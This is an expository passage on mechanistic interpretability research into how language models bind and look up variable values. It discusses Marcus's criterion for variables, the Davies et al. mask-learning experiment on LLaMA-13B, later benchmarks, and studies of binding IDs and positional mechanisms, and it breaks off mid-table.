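An older account of variables, which Davies and colleagues cite when they introduce variable binding, centers on whether a system can handle new values. It comes from *Relations between Variables* (2001), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus requires, among other properties, that a system with variables can apply its operations to arbitrary values, so an addition operation must accept any two numbers. He describes an operation over a variable as substitution. To apply f(x)=x to a number, one puts the number in place of x, whether or not the number is familiar. Looking up the answer in a table of stored cases doesn't count.

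Marcus concentrates on functions that apply to everything in their domain and give each input its own output, such as copying a number or doubling it. A new input then always requires a new output, which the system can't have memorised. In one of his examples, people see 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and when asked what goes with 1111, they answer 1111. The answer 1110 fits the examples equally well, since the last digit was always 0, and a network he trained only on numbers ending in 0 generally gave 1110.

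He attributes this to backpropagation, the usual method for adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, which changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the node it comes from. If a node is always 0 in training, its outgoing connections never change, so the network doesn't learn what to do when that node becomes 1, and what it has learned about the other digits doesn't transfer.

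Marcus allows that neural networks can have variables. If a network represents a number by the activity of a single node, a connection of strength 1 copies every number, and a connection of strength 2 doubles every number. He regards such a network as implementing an algebraic rule. The connections must treat all values alike, and whether they do depends partly on how the network encodes its inputs. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) makes a related point about rules of sameness. Depending on the encoding and the training procedure, a learner may be unable to tell apart two inputs made of letters missing from its training data.

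He also accepts that people don't always generalise this freely. In a study he cites, people learned to correct for altered feedback when pointing with a computer mouse, but the correction weakened as they pointed farther from where they had practised. He writes that whether learning extends to every case or only to similar ones is an empirical question for each skill.

### Constant across operations, constant across values

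Operation invariance and Marcus's requirement both demand that something stay constant, but they vary different things. Imagine a grid with a row for each value of x and a column for each operation. Operation invariance compares cells in the same row, for example 52 under addition and 52 under subtraction. Marcus's requirement applies down a column, where addition has to work for 52, for 352 and for every other number. If v₊(x) and v₋(x) are the values that the components deliver when the model adds and subtracts, and f₊ is the procedure that adds, the two conditions are roughly

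$$v_+(x) = v_-(x)$$

$$f_+\big(v_+(x),\, v_+(y)\big) = x + y \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

Operation invariance requires only that the two sides have the same effect on the answer. Marcus's requirement also excludes a procedure that is really a long list of stored sums.

Marcus similarly distinguishes a computer's registers, which hold values, from its instructions, which operate on them. Operation invariance tests what a register holds, while his requirement concerns the instructions.

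One of Marcus's networks shows that a system can satisfy operation invariance without meeting his requirement. It had four input nodes for the digits of a binary number and a fifth that selected the operation. The network had to copy the number when the fifth node was on and invert it, swapping 1s and 0s, when the node was off. Marcus trained it to invert all 16 possible numbers but to copy only those ending in 0. It then failed to copy 1111, although it had seen numbers ending in 1 while learning to invert.

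The four digit nodes in this network would pass both of Davies and colleagues' tests. They hold the same digits whether the network is copying or inverting, so inserting their activations from an inverting run into a copying run on the same number would change nothing. They would also pass value dependence on the numbers the network learned to copy, because inserting 0100 into a run on 1010 should make it output 0100. However, the network doesn't apply the copying operation uniformly to all values. Marcus didn't run this patching experiment, but the results follow from his description of the network.

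In the opposite case, each operation works for any pair of numbers, as Marcus requires, but the stored value depends on the operation. Suppose a calculator's addition circuit works in whole units and its subtraction circuit works in tenths. When it adds, it stores x=52 as 52. When it subtracts 21 from x, it stores 52 as 520 and 21 as 210, subtracts to get 310, and divides by ten to give 31. Inserting the stored x from the subtraction into the addition of 21 gives 520+21, or 541, instead of the 73 that operation invariance requires.

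A transformer could do something similar, since the plus or minus comes before the final token and attention heads at that token can read the sign before they fetch a value. If a set of components failed operation invariance in this way, the failure would show only that the model doesn't use a common format for both operations, not that it has no variables.

Testing a model on sums withheld from its training data isn't enough to show that it meets Marcus's requirement. The small transformer trained on sums modulo 59 had presumably been trained on every number in other sums, so it was combining familiar values in new ways. Marcus's network, by contrast, failed on a digit that it had never had to copy. In *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) argue that 25 years of larger models have not answered his criticism, because a network with no operation over variables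 can't gain one from extra parameters. They tested no language models, however, and it would take an experiment to establish whether a given model has learned such an operation.

The strongest result for operation invariance in LLaMA-13B also leaves this question open. The components that Davies and colleagues found using addition and subtraction also passed with multiplication. This adds another operation but doesn't widen the range of values tested with any of them.

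## The LLaMA-13B experiment

The two tests can check a set of components, but someone has to find the set first. LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in early 2023, has 40 layers, each with 40 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,640 components. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ ways to pick ten of them, too many to try. Davies and colleagues instead turned the tests into a training objective and used gradient descent to search for the set. They presented the results at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning and called them ongoing work and a proof of concept.

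### Learning the mask

A simpler search would patch one component at a time. On their project page, Davies and colleagues object that this is slow and often misses components that work together. Their method gives every component a weight w between 0 and 1, and the mask is the full list of weights. If v is the component's output on the prompt being run and v_a is its output on the alternate prompt, the model continues with the mixture

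$$w \cdot v + (1 - w) \cdot v_a$$

A weight of 1 leaves the component unchanged and a weight of 0 patches it completely. At 0.5, the final token receives the average of the two outputs. If one output carries 52 and the other 32, later layers won't necessarily treat the average as 42, or as any number. Intermediate weights are used for training. The model's output changes smoothly with w, so a single backward pass gives the direction in which to adjust each of the 1,640 weights.

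Patching an early component also affects later ones. When the mask changes what an early head adds to the final token's stream, every later component at that position reads the altered stream, so its own v changes before the mask mixes it with v_a. The search therefore evaluates whole combinations of patches.

To measure success, Davies and colleagues compared the logits of the original prompt's answer and the alternate prompt's answer. Value dependence calls for the alternate's answer to come out ahead, and operation invariance for the original's. They averaged over the pairs in each desideratum and added the two averages. Together with a penalty on the number of patched components, the quantity to minimise is roughly

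$$L(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{VD pairs}}(z_o - z_a) + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{OI pairs}}(z_a - z_o) + \lambda \sum_{c} (1 - w_c)^{0.5}$$

VD and OI stand for value dependence and operation invariance, z_o and z_a are the patched model's logits for the original's and the alternate's answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a mask patches ten components completely. On a value dependence pair with the answers 73 and 53, the logit for the alternate's answer, 53, is then higher by 2. On an operation invariance pair with the answers 73 and 31, the logit for the original's answer, 73, is higher by 3. With λ at 0.03, the setting for the main results, the loss on these two pairs is −2 − 3 + 0.3, or −4.7. Patching an eleventh component would lower the loss only if it improved the two margins by more than 0.03 in total.

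The exponent of 0.5 makes the penalty larger when the same total weight is spread over more components. Patching four components a quarter of the way gives a penalty of 4 × √0.25 = 2, while patching one component completely gives a penalty of 1. Most weights should therefore end up close to 0 or 1. After training, Davies and colleagues rounded every weight to 0 or 1, which usually made little difference to the scores.

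The mask with the lowest loss need not have the highest accuracy on the tests, because the loss rewards a wider margin on a pair that already passes as much as it rewards turning a failure into a pass. The loss also compares only two answers, so a patch could lift 53 above 73 while the model outputs something else.

The training set had 90 examples with two-digit values and either addition or subtraction, and the test set had another 90. As before, patching affected only what each component adds at the final token, and an answer counted as correct if its first digit was correct. To save memory, training alternated between steps on the value dependence loss and steps on the operation invariance loss. With only 90 examples for 1,640 weights, the mask could easily have overfit to the training prompts, so the test set scores serve as a check for this.

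### What the masks scored

The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The multiplication columns use the same masks, which were trained only on addition and subtraction.

| Patched components | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | 91 | 11 | 93 |
| ten, found with value dependence alone | 93 | 11 | 82 | 13 |
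| ten, found with both tests | 84 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

With nothing patched, value dependence scores 18% only because some pairs of answers happen to share a first digit. If the two digits were independent and spread evenly from 1 to 9, they would match one time in nine, or 11%, which is the score for multiplication. The 91% on operation invariance is how often LLaMA-13B gets the first digit right without patching. This is a rough ceiling for the other masks, since even a perfect patch can't be expected to correct the model's arithmetic errors.

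The mask trained only on value dependence reaches that ceiling, at 93%, but drops to 11% on operation invariance. Coincidental matches alone would give about 11%, so the original prompt's answer has almost disappeared. Components that write the finished answer would produce this pattern.

The mask trained on both tests scores 84% on value dependence and 82% on operation invariance. Compared with the mask trained on value dependence alone, it scores nine points lower on that test and 71 points higher on operation invariance. Both masks contain ten components, so the size of the patch can't explain the difference. The mask trained on both tests is still below the ceiling on each, so the patch fails on some prompts that the model can handle.

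In the multiplication tests, both prompts in a value dependence pair use multiplication, while the prompts in an operation invariance pair switch between addition and multiplication. The full mask scores 84% on value dependence and 91% on operation invariance. Davies and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign that the ten components copy values before the model operates on them. Only the operation invariance score really supports that. The mask trained on value dependence alone has components that seem to write answers, yet it scores 82% on value dependence and only 13% on operation invariance.

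The 93% in the top row doesn't show skill at multiplication, because half of the work in those pairs may be addition, and an estimate is often enough to get the first digit of a product. If the values here also had two digits, a typical product would be 52×21 = 1,092, and rounding to 50×20 = 1,000 gives the same first digit.

### Which components the search picked

Davies and colleagues list both sets, and their numbering of layers and heads appears to start from 0.

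| Training objective | Attention heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| value dependence alone | none | 18, 27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 35, 36 |
| both tests | layer 11: head 11; layer 12: heads 0 and 7; layer 15: heads 11 and 25; layer 17: head 17; layer 18: heads 11 and 18; layer 19: head 20 | 27 |

Only attention heads can bring 52 to the final token, and nine of the ten components in one mask are heads. This gives little support to the copying hypothesis, because 1,600 of the 1,640 components are heads and ten picked at random would include between nine and ten heads on average. The position of the heads is better evidence. All nine lie in layers 11 to 19, between about a quarter and a half of the way through the network, and a random draw would very rarely put them all in so narrow a band. The other mask is equally strong evidence because it contains no heads, only ten MLP layers, nine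 of them in layer 27 or later. The hypothesis also predicts this order, with copying in the earlier layers and writing the answer in the later ones.

MLP 27 appears in both masks but doesn't fit this division well. It sits eight layers after the last of the nine heads. If those heads were the only source of information about x at the final token, replacing their 52 with 32 would make every later component there compute exactly what it computes on the alternate prompt. Patching MLP 27 too would then add nothing, and the penalty should have removed it. The search kept it, which suggests that some unpatched components also bring in information about x, and that MLP 27 would still compute partly from the old value if it weren't patched. It's also possible that the optimisation settled on a solution with one unnecessary component.

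Alternatively, MLP 27 may help write the answer, as it presumably does in the other mask. Including such a component would still lower the summed loss if it improved value dependence by more than it hurt operation invariance. On an operation invariance pair, MLP 27 would then insert part of the wrong answer, which might explain some of the drop from 91% to 82%. Davies and colleagues describe all ten components as circuitry that copies values. Testing the nine heads without MLP 27 would show whether that description holds for the whole set, but the paper does not report this test.

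### How many components it takes

The number ten comes from the choice of λ. In an appendix, Davies and colleagues describe training masks with different penalties, which gave masks of different sizes, and testing each on held-out problems. Masks with too few components did badly on value dependence. The researchers interpret this as a sign that too many of the value-copying heads were left unpatched, so the old value still got through. Masks with about ten components were the smallest that scored highly on both tests. The same masks showed a similar pattern on multiplication.

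They repeated the series with value dependence as the only objective. None of those masks, whatever its size, reached high accuracy on both tests. Without this check, a reader of the results table could suspect that a slightly larger or smaller mask would have found the copying heads without operation invariance.

Davies and colleagues used held-out problems to choose λ. If the scores in the table come from those same problems, they are slightly too high, because the choice favoured a mask that happened to do well on them. This affects the multiplication scores less, provided that λ was chosen on addition and subtraction only.

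A threshold of ten also depends on what counts as a component. If the search had used single neurons, or the separate parts of a head that determine where it reads and what it copies, it might have shown that only a fraction of each head matters. Davies and colleagues chose whole heads and MLP layers as a compromise, since a finer division localises the behaviour more precisely but takes more computation.

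### How precise the figures are

For an accuracy of 84% on 90 examples, the usual 95% interval extends about eight points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 90 examples cover both tests. An even split would give each test 45 examples, which fits the published figures, since all twelve accuracies in the table match a whole number of correct answers out of 45 (84%, for example, is 38 out of 45). If each test had 90 examples, about half of the scores should have been odd numbers of 90ths, which round to other percentages. With 45 examples, the interval around 84% extends about eleven points either way.

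Several of the differences amount to only a few prompts. The full mask's drop on operation invariance, from 91% to 82%, is four prompts, and it also scores four prompts lower on value dependence than the mask trained on that test alone. The results can't establish whether the mask works better between addition and multiplication (91%) than between addition and subtraction (82%). But sampling error can't plausibly explain the main contrast, in which adding the second test to the objective raised operation invariance from 5 prompts to 37.

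These intervals cover only sampling variation in the test prompts. Retraining a mask from another starting point, or on another 90 examples, might select different heads with similar scores. Davies and colleagues don't report repeated runs at the same setting, so it's unclear how many of the nine heads would be selected every time.

### Comparisons the study did not make

All the results come from one model, LLaMA-13B, which is now more than three years old. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the two tests on a newer model. Later work applied the same method to a different kind of binding, in prompts about which box holds which object.

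The experiment also lacked a comparison with random masks of equal size. This would take little compute, and the result is fairly predictable. Ten components chosen at random from 1,640 would usually have little to do with x, so patching them should leave the model near its unpatched scores of 18% and 91%. A random mask drawn only from the heads in layers 11 to 19 would be a harder test, because it would show whether many heads in those layers would work as well as these nine.

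Other good candidates of the same size would make a still better comparison, but they are hard to rank. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the standard way of scoring a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them). Researchers replace everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng and colleagues compared equally sized circuits from four automated search methods on four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well than the other circuit.

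They attribute this partly to the replacement, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases of wrong ranking, 96 rankings reversed. These rates don't carry over to LLaMA-13B, where the patch replaces ten components and leaves 1,630 running. But that patch also creates a mixture that no ordinary prompt produces, such as heads that deliver 32 while the rest of the network still processes a prompt with 52. A small advantage for one set of ten heads over another would therefore be weak evidence that it is the right one.

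Davies and colleagues also never removed the ten components to test whether the model needs them to answer. Their patches show that changing the components' output is usually enough to change the answer. If the model still answered 73 with the ten removed, other components must be able to supply the 52.

The paper leaves comparison with other search methods to future work. One such method, automatic circuit discovery, removes connections step by step as long as the model's behaviour is preserved. Davies and colleagues point out that their own patches can be designed to change behaviour as well as preserve it, and value dependence requires such a change. It is not known whether an existing method would have found the same heads given the same prompts.

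### Mask learning since 2023

Two years later, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods more broadly, though on other tasks. It is a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, and learned masks appear in both of its tracks.

One track asks for circuits. The benchmark keeps a circuit's connections and replaces the rest with activations from a counterfactual prompt. It then compares m, the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, across three networks:

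$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes and take the area between the resulting curve and 1, so lower scores are better and 0 is ideal. They tested one mask-learning method, uniform gradient sampling, against methods that use gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. The best of these overall was a form of attribution patching with integrated gradients. The only scores for the learned mask come from two small models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters:

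| Task and model | Learned mask | Attribution patching | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| name completion, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| name completion, Qwen-2.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

In name completion, a model continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The learned mask does about as well as attribution on this task and clearly worse on the multiple-choice questions, but it does far better than chance throughout.

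The method has no scores for the larger models because it needed too much memory, even on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. It therefore has no arithmetic score either, since Mueller and colleagues evaluated arithmetic circuits only on Llama-3.1 8B. The 2023 search avoided this problem by masking components instead of connections. LLaMA-13B has roughly 1.3 million possible connections between components, while the mask has 1,640 weights. A mask over components can show that a head matters, but not which later components use its output.

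In the follow-up competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team used mask learning as a second step, starting with a mask based on attribution scores and refining it by training. This raised the score for name completion in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.37 on a companion measure that rewards components for helping performance, where higher is better. Averaging the refined mask with three attribution methods gave 2.43, the best score in the competition for that task. Arad and colleagues found no clear overall winner, because the best method depended on the measure.

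Learned masks did much better in models whose weights are mostly zero, where they found far smaller circuits than attribution did at every level of performance (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a later version of the method, in which the mask selects a fixed number of heads and stays binary during the forward pass, so it needs no rounding afterwards. It also trains a separate mask for each direction of patching between two runs. In arithmetic, that would mean checking that the heads that turn 73 into 53 can also turn 53 back into 73.

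*MechRL* (2026) notes that each mask still has to be trained from scratch for a single behaviour and doesn't help find the next. The transfer to multiplication doesn't contradict this, since the model still had to look up x and only the operation was new.

The benchmark's other track is more like the 2023 study. It tests methods for finding which part of an activation carries a particular variable, using interventions whose results a causal model predicts. One of the methods, desiderata-based masking, takes its name and part of its approach from Davies and colleagues, but its mask covers individual dimensions of one activation vector instead of whole heads. Mueller and colleagues call it a strong baseline. It generally came second to distributed alignment search, which learns new directions in the activation space and so isn't limited to the existing dimensions.

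The arithmetic task in this track tests for a variable that represents the carry in two-digit addition. For example, the original prompt might be 17+25 (42), which has a carry, and the alternate 30+47 (77), which doesn't. Moving only the carry from the alternate to the original should then produce 32, the answer to neither prompt. In Llama-3.1, the mask produced the predicted answer in 47% of cases on average across layers, compared with 54% for distributed alignment search and 35% for replacing the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success here and suggest that the model may have no such variable. They had excluded prompts that the model got wrong, so its arithmetic errors can't explain the low scores, as they partly could in LLaMA-13B.

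In the follow-up competition, more flexible methods beat distributed alignment search on questions about cities, but the only one with a reported carry score for Llama-3.1 got 53%, which is no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. A mask over whole heads is much less prone to this, because it can only switch existing components between two activations that the model produced.

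## How the model finds the right value

In the prompt "x=52, y=21, x+y=", the heads that copy x in LLaMA-13B have to pick out 52 rather than 21. Value dependence and operation invariance can't show how they do it, because x has the same name and position in both prompts of a pair. The model might use the name, the position of the assignment in the prompt, or a direct pointer to the number. Researchers have studied this mostly with prompts about objects in boxes or about people and what they like. Of the experiments below, only those on written working use arithmetic, so applying the other results to this prompt is an extrapolation.

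### Seven boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) applied the mask method of Davies and colleagues to LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from the same family. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes labelled with random letters, and the model has to complete a sentence about one box. A prompt might include "The apple is in Box F" and end with "Box F contains the". The letter acts like a variable's name and the object like its value, but the task requires no calculation. The descriptions mention the object before the box, while the final sentence mentions the box first, so the model can't answer by finding a matching stretch of text and copying the next word. LLaMA-7B got 66% right, compared with 14% for guessing.

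Before training any masks, they looked for the attention heads that matter, using path patching. This variant of activation patching changes only what one component passes to another. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. After pruning, 72 heads remained in four groups:

| Group | Heads | Where they write | Apparent role |
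|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | the earlier mention of the queried letter | gather information about that statement |
| C | 20 | the letter in the question | detect the position of the right object |
| B | 7 | the final token | bring that position to the final token |
| A | 40 | the final token | fetch the object from its own token |

A few heads appear in more than one group because they work at more than one token. Prakash and colleagues checked the circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output and leaving the MLPs unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 66%, while random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero.

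### Object, label or position

To find out what each group carries, they trained masks with three desiderata. They illustrate these with prompts that have only three boxes. The original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X, so the unpatched answer is "document". The alternate puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The box that the alternate asks about depends on the desideratum:

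| Desideratum | Alternate asks about | Target | What the patched heads should bring over |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | Box B | cup | the object itself |
| label | Box Y | pot | the letter Y, which leads to the pot in the original |
| position | Box C | cross | "third", which leads to the cross in the original |

The label desideratum uses a question with no right answer, since the alternate prompt has no Box Y, so heads that carry an object or its position have nothing correct to transfer. In the position desideratum, heads that carry the object would give "computer" instead of "cross", and heads that carry the letter C would have no matching box in the original prompt.

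The object desideratum is essentially value dependence, so heads that fetch the object and heads that write the answer would both pass. Operation invariance has no obvious counterpart here because the value is already the answer. The evidence that the Group A heads fetch the object is that they read mostly from the correct object's own token.

The masks selected all 40 heads in Group A for the object. They selected 5 of the 7 heads in Group B and 14 of the 20 in Group C for position. Group D didn't respond much to any of the three desiderata, and no group mainly carried the label. The model seems to turn the letter in the question into a position early on, and the heads at the final token then use the position to find the object.

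If LLaMA-13B looks up x in the same way, the search by Davies and colleagues would have missed half of the process. Value dependence doesn't detect heads that carry only a location, so the search would keep only heads like those in Group A, which carry the number after the model has found it.

Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the model needs each group, which the LLaMA-13B experiment did not do. Without Group C, the full model's accuracy fell from 66% to 4%. It fell to 19% without Group A, although that group has twice as many heads as Group C, and to 23% without Group B. Removing Group D lowered accuracy by only eight points. Other heads may partly compensate when Group A is missing, since the 72-head circuit alone scored zero without it.

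The evidence that the Group B heads carry position is weaker than the division into groups suggests. In an appendix, Prakash and colleagues patched these heads from alternates altered in various ways, and counted how often the model gave the object at the predicted place. The highest rate was 38%, with a few extra words between an object and its box. An extra statement at the start lowered the rate to 25%, as expected if the model counts from the beginning. But the rate also fell to 16% when the relevant statement named the box before the object, and to 18% when it said that the object was not in the box. Neither change affects the order of the statements, so these heads probably carry more than position.

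In the study, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on arithmetic raised its accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. The same 72 heads kept their roles and reached 88% to 89% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Inserting the output of a fine-tuned model's object-fetching heads into LLaMA-7B closed the accuracy gap. Arithmetic training therefore improved the heads that look up the contents of boxes, but this doesn't show that a model uses those heads to look up the value of x.

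### Binding IDs

An earlier proposal does not use explicit positions during lookup. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) worked mainly with LLaMA-30b and prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model must answer which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same abstract tag, a binding ID, to "Alice" and "France", and a different one to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's tag.

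On their account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word. For a name e or a country a in pair number k, the activations are roughly

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here f represents the word and b is the tag. If this is right, subtracting the first country's average activation over many prompts from the second's should cancel out the countries and leave the difference between the two tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the countries.

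The table shows accuracy in per cent, counting an answer as correct if it fits the pairs in the text:

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 100 |
| between the countries | 0 | 3 |
| between the people | 0 | 1 |
| both | 97 | 99 |

Guessing between the two countries would give a score of about 50%, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

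Exchanging tags tests binding more directly than value dependence does, because it leaves "France" and "Thailand" in place and changes only which person each belongs to. Patching 32 into a run with x=52 changes the value itself. In arithmetic, exchanging the tags of 52 and 21 in "x=52, y=21, x-y=" should change the answer from 31 to -31.

Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position information that attention uses, so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The model's answers hardly changed. Doing the same with the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general preference for countries in later positions. These results are compatible with the boxes study, although the two seem to conflict. The tag depends on whether a pair comes first or second, so it may record order, and the model can still match tags after the words have moved. The "ordering ID" found in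 Llama2-7B would fit this reading.

The tags aren't specific to countries. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, tags taken from a task about fruit produced 80% accuracy on the capitals task, tags from a task about coloured shapes produced 71%, and tags from short biographies produced 47%. The effect appeared in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model tested, but in one question-answering task the model binds by another mechanism.

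### Position, name and pointer

Most of the evidence that models find a value by its position came from short lists, often with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of words in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their ten tasks cover subjects such as boxes, musicians and laboratory experiments, but none involves arithmetic. The task closest to variable binding uses Python dictionaries stored in variables such as a and b.

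They distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism finds the place of the right group and reads the answer there. The lexical mechanism searches for the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer's own token. Normally all three lead to the same word, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which they lead to different ones:

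| Place | Original prompt | Alternate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The question is what Tim loves in the original prompt and what Ann loves in the alternate. The researchers patched the entire residual stream at the final token from the alternate into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the patch carries the position "second", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie", and if it has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

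"Pie" is also the alternate's answer, so a patch that carried the finished answer would produce the same result as a pointer. To tell the two apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the alternate's answer with a word that doesn't occur in the original, such as "cod". A patch carrying the finished answer should still make the model answer "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the original. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched the chosen layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The chosen layer therefore held a pointer, and the model retrieved the word just afterwards.

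A pointer is useful because attention reads only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", information about the name can reach the token "tea", but nothing about the drink can reach "Tim", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name token that also contains "tea". Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the first "tea", copy it to the "tea" in the question, and follow it from the final token back to "Tim".

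How much each mechanism matters depends on the position in the list. In gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the answers that did not exactly fit any of the three mechanisms were close to the position in the patch, so the model's record of position seems to become less precise in the middle of the list. The other models showed the same pattern.

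The answer's position within its group determines which of the other two mechanisms helps more. The name helps more when the answer comes last, as "tea" does, and the pointer helps more when it comes first. In an assignment such as x=52, the value follows the name, so the lexical mechanism should be the main supplement when the prompt asks for x. The model should rely more on pointers when asked which variable equals 52.

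### How well the mixture fits

To check whether three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that scores each group i in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Position favours the place i_P, name favours i_L and pointer favours i_R. Position contributes a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that varies along the list. Name and pointer each add a score to exactly one group. The weights w are learned from the model's predictions, averaged over 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three places.

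A score of 1 means that the formula's predictions are identical to the averages. On a task about musicians, the formula scored about 0.95 on average. A version that used only position and placed all the probability on a single group scored 0.44. Giving every group the same probability scored higher, at 0.50.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 exaggerates how much names and pointers add, because the position-only version gets no credit for a near miss. A version that uses only a bell curve for position scores between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stands in its group. Adding names and pointers still clearly improves the score. When the answer comes last, leaving out the name lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.75, while leaving out the pointer lowers it only to 0.92. Since the formula predicts averages, these scores don't show how often it would get an individual answer right.

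The percentages also describe what happens when the mechanisms conflict, which they don't in an ordinary prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the name or the pointer, the model gave the word that both indicated almost every time. So a 20% share in the middle of the list doesn't mean the model would get four out of five questions wrong there. Longer texts are harder, though. With about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, information about position nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the name also had less effect.

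### Two assignments in swapped order

The three mechanisms make different predictions for the reordering test, which pairs the original "x=52, y=21, x+y=" with the alternate "y=21, x=52, x+y=". Without patching, all three would get both prompts right, because a model that uses position first works out where x is. The predictions differ when a patch from the alternate to the original transfers only the information that the final token uses to look up x, before the model has fetched the number. If the model uses position, the patch would carry over "second", which is 21 in the original, so the answer would become 42. If it uses a name, the patch would carry over x, and if it uses a pointer, the patch would carry over a pointer to 52. The answer would stay at 73 in both cases.

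The result also depends on which step the patch replaces. If the patch comes after the model has fetched the number, it replaces 52 with 52 and the answer stays at 73, whatever mechanism found the number. Heads like those in Group A could therefore pass a reordering test even though the heads before them rely entirely on position. To find out how the model looks up x, one would have to patch the earlier heads.

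An answer of 73 is ambiguous as well, because a patch with no effect would also leave it unchanged. Adapting the design with Ann and Tim solves this, but it takes four variables. Let the original be "x=52, y=21, k=14, j=43, x+y=" and the alternate "y=14, k=43, x=21, j=52, k+y=". If the patch affects only the lookup of the first number, the predictions are:

| What the patch brings over | Calculation | Answer |
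|---|---|---|
| a place, "second" | 21+21 | 42 |
| the name k | 14+21 | 35 |
| a pointer to 43, or the number itself | 43+21 | 64 |
| the alternate's finished sum | 43+14 | 57 |
| nothing relevant | 52+21 | 73 |

All five answers start with different digits, so scoring only the first digit would work. One could distinguish a pointer from the number itself by changing k in the alternate to a number the original doesn't contain, as with "cod".

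Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two prompts that ask which box the ball is in. The original says "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q", and the alternate gives the same statements in the opposite order. They replaced the original's activations at the letters A and Q with those at the same letters in the alternate, so that A carried the mark of the second statement and Q that of the first. A model that goes by position should then answer A, although the text still puts the ball in Q. Patching layers 12 to 19 of gemma-2-2b-it had this effect, which was about as strong as the positional effect at the final token.

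With only two assignments, each is at one end of the list, where position mattered most in the tests with boxes and names. If arithmetic prompts work the same way, patching the lookup in the swapped pair should mostly give 42. In a program with 20 assignments, variable names should matter more for the variables in the middle.

### When the model works out a value

A model can also delay finding a value until it needs it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied this with arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2; A=?". The models wrote out their working before giving the answer, a format known as chain of thought (CoT). For each token position and layer, Kudo and colleagues trained a probe to predict a variable's value, and recorded the best accuracy before and after the working began. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B,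 in per cent:

| Problem | Variable | Before the working | During the working |
|---|---|---|---|
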